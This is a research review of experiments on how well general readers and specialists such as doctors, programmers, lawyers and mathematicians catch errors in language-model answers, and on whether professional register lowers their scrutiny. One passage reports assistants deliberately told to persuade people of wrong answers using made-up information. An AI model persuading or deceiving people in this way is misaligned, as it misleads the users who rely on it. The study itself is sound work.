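Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether people trust a machine that sounds like a member of their group. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, they recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is common among LGBTQ+ people in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion from a simulated language model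 or work out the answer themselves. The model used standard American English for one video and the participant's own dialect or slang for the other.

Speakers of African American English accepted slightly fewer suggestions in their own variety than in standard English, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and trusted the model less when it used their variety. Among speakers of Queer slang, the difference in acceptance was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.09), although the paper's abstract implies that both groups relied more on standard English. Both results come only from participants who recognised the variety the model was imitating, about 400 in each group.

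The experiment can't show whether familiar language hides errors, because Basoah and colleagues withheld the suggested answers. Participants saw only the introductory wording, such as an offer to help and an expression of moderate confidence, and had to decide whether to rely on an answer they couldn't read. This design isolates the effect of the wording on trust.

Even so, participants did not trust the model more when it sounded like a member of their group. Some found the imitation forced or mocking, and some objected to a machine using their community's language at all. Specialists might also find clumsy jargon forced or mocking, but they are less likely to object to a machine using medical terms, which they already see in databases and clinical software.

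Participants also described the standard English as more professional, more reliable and easier to understand. These speakers trusted the professional-sounding language slightly more than the language of their own group. For a doctor reading a clinical answer, other doctors' language is also the language that sounds professional, so the slightly lower reliance on African American English is poor evidence that doctors would resist a model that writes like another doctor.

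## Same answer, different presentation: experiments with general readers

An adviser that copies its user's style gives every user a different text, so researchers can control the content better by showing everyone the same answer and changing only its length, its tone or the kind of page it appears on. Several studies have done this with general readers, though none varied professional register. Because they included both right and wrong answers, their results can help separate how much readers trust an answer from how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

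### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the models' answers were correct.

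On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers measured with the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.50. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers averaged 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual assumption that suspicion is normally distributed, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about likely errors that the models' explanations didn't convey.

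The readers' scores may be somewhat too low. The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for tied ratings, and people repeat round numbers far more often than a model repeats a probability. Standard software gives half credit for ties, which would avoid the problem.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Each increase in length made readers more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with the longest version and 0.57 with the shortest, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Length therefore seems to have changed readers' criterion but not their discrimination.

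This effect could work against the hypothesis for specialists. Clinical shorthand is usually shorter than a plain explanation of the same advice, so if specialists also find longer answers reassuring, they might be more suspicious of a matched answer than a plain one.

But these readers had little knowledge to check the answers against. After reading the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they chose their own, and 82% of the time it matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

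### Chats, articles and forum posts

A chatbot's conversational format may itself affect how closely people scrutinize its answers. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, which reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants rated the credibility of short texts on subjects such as appendicitis and the *Titanic*. They either read the texts as an encyclopedia page, watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, or heard a voice assistant speak them. Half of the texts contained errors, including some contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

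In the second experiment, the gap between ratings for accurate and inaccurate texts was smaller in the chat format than on the encyclopedia page (p = 0.029), but in the first it was not reliably smaller (p = 0.212). The voice assistant narrowed the gap in both experiments. Labelling the formats as ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no detectable difference.

Ease of reading doesn't explain the results. Participants found the chat and the encyclopedia page about equally easy to follow (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment, 5.77 and 5.90 in the second). They found the voice assistant hardest to follow, yet judged its information more credible than the encyclopedia's. The chat gave people a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being than the encyclopedia page did (3.72 compared with 2.49 in the first experiment). This fits better with the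 idea that experts trust a text because it sounds like a colleague, but Anderl and colleagues did not vary this impression separately. Participants also watched a video of someone else's chat, which makes it harder to read at their own pace.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a larger effect without video. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts as images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The two false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The table gives average credibility ratings out of 5.

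| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format made the false texts more credible but had no reliable effect on the credibility of the true ones. Readers seem to have become worse at telling true texts from false ones, rather than more trusting overall. Frequent chatbot users were no less affected than people who rarely used chatbots.

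Readers did worst with the forum, where the posts carried a username that suggested expertise in health. They may have trusted the false claims because a professional seemed to be making them, or they may have responded to the thread and the voting buttons, which the other formats lacked. The article also differed in having a photograph. There were only two false texts, so a peculiarity of either could have produced much of the difference. The researchers also excluded 49 people who couldn't say which format they had seen, which can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. They did not measure participants' medical knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether a doctor would have rated urine therapy higher in a chat window.

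### A warm tone and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants look things up while answering six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the subject further.

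A warm tone multiplied the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot by about 2.1 when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and 1.9 when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first effect because the second fell just short of significance. But the two are almost the same size, so warmth seems to have increased trust in everything the chatbot wrote. The warm tone had no reliable effect on participants' accuracy or on whether they consulted other sources.

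The contrast in warmth was also modest, since participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66. Praise and emojis are very different from how consultants write to each other, so the experiment is better evidence about friendliness than about professional language.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the answer. A browser extension recorded 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

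### Challenges in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found similar differences in everyday use. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from WildChat and other publicly shared conversations. A language model labelled the next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they responded to a claim or recommendation.

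This scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had rates above 70%. They were more common when the conversation began with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when it began with a request for writing help (5.2%).

Users scrutinised some kinds of answers more than others. Relative to acceptance, they checked 1.83 times as often and challenged 2.09 times as often when the model declined a request. Both figures were about 1.2 when the answer suggested verifying the information, and only 1.10 and 1.04 when it expressed uncertainty. Users also checked and challenged more when answers included web links, but the links may not have caused this, since users who are already sceptical may ask for them.

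Overall, the wording of an answer predicted the user's reaction poorly, and the task and the stage of the conversation predicted it better. About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and only 1.3% contained a web address.

These records can't show how well users detect errors, because Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were correct. The 28.7% figure also excludes people who checked an answer elsewhere and carried on, and it includes people who asked the same chatbot whether it was sure.

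### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, however well it writes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students first answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

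The table shows, for three of the four experiments, how often it persuaded the student in that last conversation. In some groups, students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Student's view before the last conversation | Correct answers revealed | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
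| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

When students learned the correct answers, they trusted the bad assistant much less. Without that feedback, it made no clear difference that the assistant was always wrong (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Students' trust was also high from the start, before they had any evidence that the assistant was reliable.

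The third experiment can also be used to roughly separate trust from discrimination. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation with it. In the first four rounds, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversations persuaded them 81% of the time when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded them 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. If rejecting the assistant's answer counts as an objection, d′ (discrimination) was about 0.93 for conversations and −0.21 for hints, and c (reluctance to object) was 0.41 for conversations and −0.57 for hints.

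So conversation made students more trusting and also better at telling good advice from bad. An argument, unlike a bare answer, contains claims that a reader can test. The rival hypothesis predicts this kind of benefit from precise technical wording, although the experiment did not vary how technical the arguments were. One group of students always got right advice and the other always got wrong advice, so the comparison between good and bad advice is also a comparison between different people.

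A fourth experiment compared an assistant running on GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same task. In the last round, the human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The model persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time. People seemed to tell true advice from false less well when it came from the model (d′, a measure of this ability, was about 0.4 compared with 0.8), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

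Jones and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make up false information, so an ordinary chatbot's accidental mistakes may be easier to resist.

### Sources, contradictions and online research

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people on features of an answer that might help readers find its errors. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as length did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are useful to any reader because noticing them takes attention but no knowledge of the subject.

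An honest statement of doubt can also help readers judge whether an answer is right. In the experiments on length, readers were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the model's stated confidence roughly matched the probability it had computed internally. Among these, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers they chose themselves did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

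More elaborate procedures have worked less well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, then answered again. The model was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

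Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a hit rate of 38%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.6, so they could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones but leaned strongly towards accepting both. In 40 of the 72 cases, they had got contradictory statements from the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model's replies included arguments for the right answer, so these hardly count as detections.

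Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not reliably raise overall accuracy. These participants were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both arguments also made people more cautious in general. The odds they gave to the model's preferred answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other participants.

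The second study gave people internet access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one after reading GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Independent experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help.

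The online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. This can easily happen with a long answer that contains one error, because most of what the reader looks up will be true. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer did about as well, answering 73% correctly. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, though a group of ten is too small to show that working alone is better.

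### Readers who know the subject

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that participants did well by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. If so, they succeeded because they knew some answers that the model got wrong, and questioning the model contributed little.

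Experts have more such knowledge, so the length effect is among the least likely to carry over to them. A pharmacologist, unlike a layperson, can check the extra sentences in a long explanation of a drug interaction, and each one is another chance to find a mistake. Experts would probably also be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the participants in most of these experiments. Jones and colleagues found that students were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their own answer. In the third experiment, each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about a quarter. Even so, the assistant often talked students out of correct answers they had held with 95% confidence.

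Knowledge may be less effective at preventing a general rise in trust, such as the one warmth seems to have produced. It gave no protection against such a rise in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. An expert could therefore remain good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still object less often to a pleasant chatbot.

Experts also have a partial substitute for the feedback that students needed. A cardiologist who asks about a familiar drug can tell at once whether the answer is right and adjust their trust accordingly. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and on those questions even a cardiologist gets no immediate feedback. A good record on familiar questions might lead the cardiologist to trust the chatbot on unfamiliar ones, where it may be less accurate.

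Feeling familiar with a subject is a poor guide to whether one can check an answer about it. In the experiment on warmth, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. They were general readers rating themselves, so this doesn't show that expertise is harmful. But it suggests a risk for specialists who ask about a neighbouring field, where they recognise the terms but don't know enough to spot an error.

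## Specialists checking language-model answers in their own field

Specialists can check a chatbot's answers in their own field against what they know, which general readers can seldom do. Several groups of researchers have watched specialists do this. Only one of these studies, with programmers, compared the answers with anything like a plain-language version. The others can show what experts miss, and sometimes how often, but they can't show why.

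### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied experts who were very well placed to spot errors. Ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. A question-answering system then searched the papers and wrote answers using Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model.

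The researchers had already built a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories, based on 68 answers about other scientists' papers. The ten experts first read the answers without seeing the scheme, thinking aloud and noting any shortcomings. Then they judged the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions drawn from the scheme. The table shows how many of the ten noted some of the errors at each stage. The second column seems to count only errors that an expert had not already noted.

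| Error | Without prompting | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Irrelevant material | 8 | 1 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts needed little help to find substantive errors. When one of them asked what a diffractive optic is, the system replied that it modifies light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The expert objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name indicates, and that the other processes are irrelevant. The answer sounded technical, but its technical terms exposed the mistake, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

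Only one expert noticed any invented citations at first, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight experts found some, according to the paper's table, although the text names only five. Experts overlooked these errors because they didn't check the references. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know language models invent citations, and that checking references takes time. Register is an unlikely explanation, because a reference looks much the same in a technical text and a plain one.

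Wordy answers hid faults more simply, by surrounding them with background and speculation, much of it true, so the expert first had to work out which sentences were supposed to answer the question. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made and got an almost entirely correct description of their properties and uses, but nothing about how they are made. This expert noticed, but a reader who checked the answer one sentence at a time might have found nothing wrong.

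The researchers based their finding about wordiness on their own reading of the answers. They did not compare long and short versions, so they don't know how many errors the extra text hid. Eight experts complained about wordiness without being asked, which suggests it annoyed them more than it impressed them.

The study gives no hit rate either, because nobody established how many errors each answer contained. An error that an expert missed on both readings would not appear in the results. The experts also always used the checklist on the second reading, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the answers. A group that reread them without the checklist would have shown how much.

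An early study of ChatGPT and YouChat also turned up an invented source. In *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023), ten specialists rated 200 answers to questions they had written about their own fields. The answers scored 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, but their accuracy was uneven. A neuroscientist rated one as completely accurate, although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. A toxicologist did catch an answer that listed the causes of anion gap acidosis when the question was about non-anion gap acidosis, an error as close to the truth as confusing hyperkalaemia with hypokalaemia.

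### Long answers with many references

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly that people become worse at recognising errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two analysts judged the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

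The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and the evaluators scored the answers on criteria including correctness and depth. The second had seven questions about everyday matters, such as the rights of passengers on a delayed bus. The third had six questions designed to mislead by referring to things that don't exist, and the evaluators only had to report errors.

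The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were poor. They also rarely objected to irrelevant material. One task was to help plan a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with mid-May as the only possible date. LeChat recommended three blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May.

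The paper's main example of an error that every evaluator accepted is weaker than it first appears. A question in the third round asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education, and no evaluator objected to Gemini's answer. But Gemini had correctly said that there was no such charter before describing other work by UNESCO, which an evaluator could reasonably find helpful. LeChat's answer, which said that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025, would be a better test of whether fluent prose can make evaluators miss a false claim.

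Three evaluators are also too few to estimate how often people miss such things. Even if 63% of similar readers would have objected to an answer, there would be a 5% chance that none of these three did. The evaluators also didn't agree much. When they rated the relevance of one answer about a journey, one gave the lowest score, one the middle score and one the highest.

They also weren't specialists in most of what they read. All were researchers in communication and technology, judging answers about sport, buses and the Portuguese health service. The study therefore provides little evidence about experts in their own field, but it shows that a few trained researchers who were looking for faults could still take length and references as signs of quality. The evaluators and analysts also found the work overwhelming, so tiredness may have made them rely on these signs more.

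The study did not make the comparison needed to test the claim about fluency. All four chatbots wrote fluently, and the questions and scoring method changed between rounds. A proper test would put the same errors into fluent and clumsy versions of an answer. To test register, the versions would need to be professional and plain instead.

### Replies drafted in a doctor's name

A simulation from 2025 provides firmer figures, because the researchers knew where the errors were. A team from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

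- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

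These figures also show that some physicians missed errors in drafts they had edited. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, but no more than nine sent any one faulty draft unedited, so at least four changed something in each faulty draft and left the mistake in. They were paying some attention to the drafts, perhaps to the tone or phrasing, but not enough to the medical content.

The hit rate was at most 35% for each error. Medical Economics gives no false-alarm rate, and one would be hard to define, because a physician may rewrite a sound draft only to make it friendlier. A hit rate of 35% would give a d′ of about 1.3 if the physicians had wrongly changed the medical content of 5% of the sound drafts, but only about 0.5 if they had changed 20%.

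These drafts come close to register matching. The model writes as the doctor, for the doctor to send, so a successful draft sounds like something the reader might have written. If a familiar voice lowers scrutiny, it should do so here. However, the drafts are written the way doctors write to patients, not to each other. A reply to a worried parent is mostly in plain language, and most of the physicians still missed the ketoacidosis, so plain wording evidently doesn't make every error easy for an expert to spot.

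Routine and trust in the AI could explain the result just as well, and both could occur even if the drafts sounded nothing like a doctor. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, and the researchers suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention heavy workloads and the tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI's seems plausible. Accepting a draft that is ready to send is the easiest option, particularly for a doctor with a full inbox. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

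The type of error may also have mattered. The reply about the stomach bug left out the possibility of ketoacidosis, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission. To catch it, they had to think of something the reply didn't mention, as experts must when models leave facts out of answers to them.

Two more groups of physicians would have helped to separate these explanations. One would have written replies without a draft, to show how many doctors overlook ketoacidosis when they have only the parent's message. The other would have received the same errors in an impersonal form, such as a list of points to include. Without these groups, the simulation shows how often physicians let errors through but not whether writing the drafts in a doctor's voice contributed.

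Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Researchers built a tool for the analysis to compare AI drafts with real replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. It quotes Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". If the hypothesis is right, physicians would miss more mistakes in drafts that sound like a doctor, but the analysis compared texts and did not test which mistakes physicians noticed.

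### Programmers and AI-written code

The clearest measurements come from programming, because researchers can usually establish whether code is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether other code has produced a correct result. Three researchers independently reviewed the assertions. Each programmer judged ten, some correct and some incorrect.

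One piece of code, for example, lists the numbers that two lists have in common, each number once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is a single 1. A plausible but incorrect assertion kept the duplicate from the first list and required two 1s, so it rejected the right result.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and caught 49% of the incorrect ones. These figures give a hit rate of 0.49, a false-alarm rate of 0.26, a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. The programmers had some ability to tell the two kinds of assertion apart, but leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or not, so they could not use it to spot the incorrect ones.

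This experiment also comes closest to comparing technical and plain wording. Most of the assertions had a comment in ordinary English describing what they checked, and the rest had none. If plain language exposes errors that technical language hides, the comments should have improved the programmers' accuracy, but overall they didn't.

But the effect depended on whether the comment was accurate. Only one of the four kinds of comment described the assertion exactly. The others added a condition, left one out or did both. These inaccurate comments multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 0.58 compared with the exact ones, which is like a fall from 65% to 52%. They also made programmers more confident than having no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99). An accurate explanation in plain language may therefore help, even though the comments as a whole did not.

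Every programmer also saw the code itself along with any comments, so the experiment can't show whether programmers would catch more errors if they read only a plain version. All of them knew Python, but they came from a range of professions, so they weren't all specialists in the way a cardiologist is.

Kaufman and Murali then asked ten developers to think aloud while judging assertions. The developers often compared each part of an assertion with the written description of what the code should do. An assertion can pass that test if it mentions all the right things but combines them wrongly. This resembles the rough comparison behind the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark fail to notice that it should be Noah. It suggests that familiar elements can reassure a reader even in a language as precise as Python.

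*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, which matches the result for physicians given wrong advice under the same two labels.

In the same experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Errors are harder to find in complex code, even for readers who know the language well, and the same could be true of dense clinical paragraphs. Making a text more professional often makes it more complex too, so an experimenter could mistake an effect of complexity for one of register.

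Programmers may not review AI-written code the way they intend to. In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey, 64.9% of 239 code reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. If they still had doubts at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it with an AI label. The practitioners spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the code but deliberately didn't score whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

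*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, reports that 99.1% had at least once accepted AI-written code in which they later discovered a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more of these bugs (a correlation of 0.66). This fits the register-matching hypothesis, but the data are self-reported, and code can look right because it is tidy, because it runs or because it resembles the developer's own. The survey can't give a hit rate, since nobody knows how many bugs the developers caught or never discovered.

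### Lawyers and mathematicians

No published trial seems to have planted errors in AI-written briefs and counted how many the lawyers caught. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. Some of these filings came from people representing themselves, and court records leave out fabrications that lawyers caught before filing. As with the NASA experts, a filer who never looked up the case wasn't necessarily misled by the wording.

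Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs, but they tested AI models on them instead of lawyers. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its flags were right, so a lawyer relying on it would investigate more false alarms than real errors. Lawyers could take the same test, and if some of them read the excerpts in plain language, it could also show whether register affects how many errors they find.

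A fabricated case is easy to expose because a search will fail to find it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries of real cases harder to detect. One described asking legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer but cite a real case that doesn't support it. The lawyer has to read the case to find the error, whether the answer is written in legal or plain language. The interviews don't show how often lawyers miss such errors.

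Legal experts can reject a text written in their own register. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, where they had to draft a judgment. The examiners were reading to award marks, which probably made them more critical than a busy lawyer with a draft to file. Their marks also don't show how many errors they found.

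Mathematicians who referee AI-written proofs read critically too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs of research problems. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and they found errors in 13 of the 16. The researchers merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors and treated it as complete, so a mistake that every referee missed would count as correct. Comparing each referee's report with the merged list would give a rough estimate of the share of errors a referee catches, though the estimate would probably be too high.

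Experts also disagree about what is wrong with a proof. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI on research-level mathematics, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 questions. They rated each answer's progress on a scale from 0 to 3. Two graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. The kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. The graders had even more trouble agreeing on the exact nature of the errors in failed attempts.

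It is difficult to measure what mathematicians miss in proofs that an AI has written unaided, because experts may disagree about whether a step is an error or an acceptable shortcut. Planting an error in a proof that several mathematicians already accept would avoid much of this problem. Experimenters could then show the altered step to some readers in dense notation and to others in words.

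## What the cases varied, and an experiment that would isolate register

To show that register makes experts miss errors, researchers need expert readers, two wordings of the same claim, and right and wrong versions of each. They need to count both the errors readers catch and the needless objections they raise. The table checks one study from each of the eight cases against these requirements.

| Study | Readers | Experts in the matter judged? | Register varied? | Correctness varied? | Content held fixed? | False alarms counted? |
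|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins: ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT users | Unknown | Measured only | No | No | No |
| Palta and colleagues: answers to expert users | Copilot users | About 7% | Level observed only | No | No | No |
| Cantor and Marsh: Moses illusion | Biology and history graduate students | Yes, in their own field | No | Wrong premises planted | One wording only | By Speckmann and Unkelbach, with other students |
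| Väth and colleagues: added jargon | 430 online readers | 84 of them | Jargon added | Good and circular explanations | No | No, ratings only |
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong advice to doctors | 27 radiologists | Yes | No | Yes | One wording only | Indirectly |
| Rahman and colleagues: style-matching adviser | 240 investors | Few | Personal style only | No single right answer | Yes | No |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero: same text, different format | 405 general readers | No | Format only | Yes | Yes | No, ratings only |
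| Kaufman and Murali: specialists checking answers | 86 programmers | All knew Python | Plain comments on some code | Yes | Code yes, comments no | Yes |

No study in the table meets all the requirements, though each requirement appears in at least one. Kaufman and Murali came close, but every programmer saw the code itself, with or without a plain comment. Väth and colleagues varied technical wording and explanation quality for readers ranging from novices to professors. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the explanation stayed the same, but that sentence added information. Their readers also rated the explanations instead of saying whether anything was wrong.

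### Lawyers reading legalese and plain English

An experiment outside the eight cases did give experts two wordings with the same meaning. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that more than 100 lawyers read contract extracts in legalese and in plain English. They recalled about 45% of the legalese and over 50% of the plain versions. People without legal training recalled about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain versions.

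The extracts contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show which wording makes mistakes harder to spot. But it counts against the claim that experts find their own register easier to read. A second group of lawyers also rated the plain contracts better overall, unlike Armstrong's management professors, who thought less of research described in plain prose.

But the legalese may not have been the lawyers' own register. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams argues that it was far more extreme than ordinary legalese. One extract used "scienter", which he found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". He considers the "simple" version ordinary legalese. If he is right, the lawyers did best with the wording closest to what they read at work, as the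 hypothesis predicts. But Adams examined only one pair of extracts, and the researchers attribute much of the difficulty of legal writing to long definitions in the middle of sentences.

An experiment on register therefore needs independent specialists to check that both texts in each pair make the same claim and that a colleague could plausibly have written the technical one.

### Readers and answers

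If the specialty were kidney medicine, the readers would be kidney specialists and doctors from an adjacent field, such as rheumatologists, who know general medical language but less about kidney disease. Everyone would read short answers to clinical questions, half in the register of kidney specialists and half in plain language. Each answer would have four versions, one correct and one incorrect in each register, and each reader would see only one of them. The questions would always be in the specialists' register, so only the technical answers would match.

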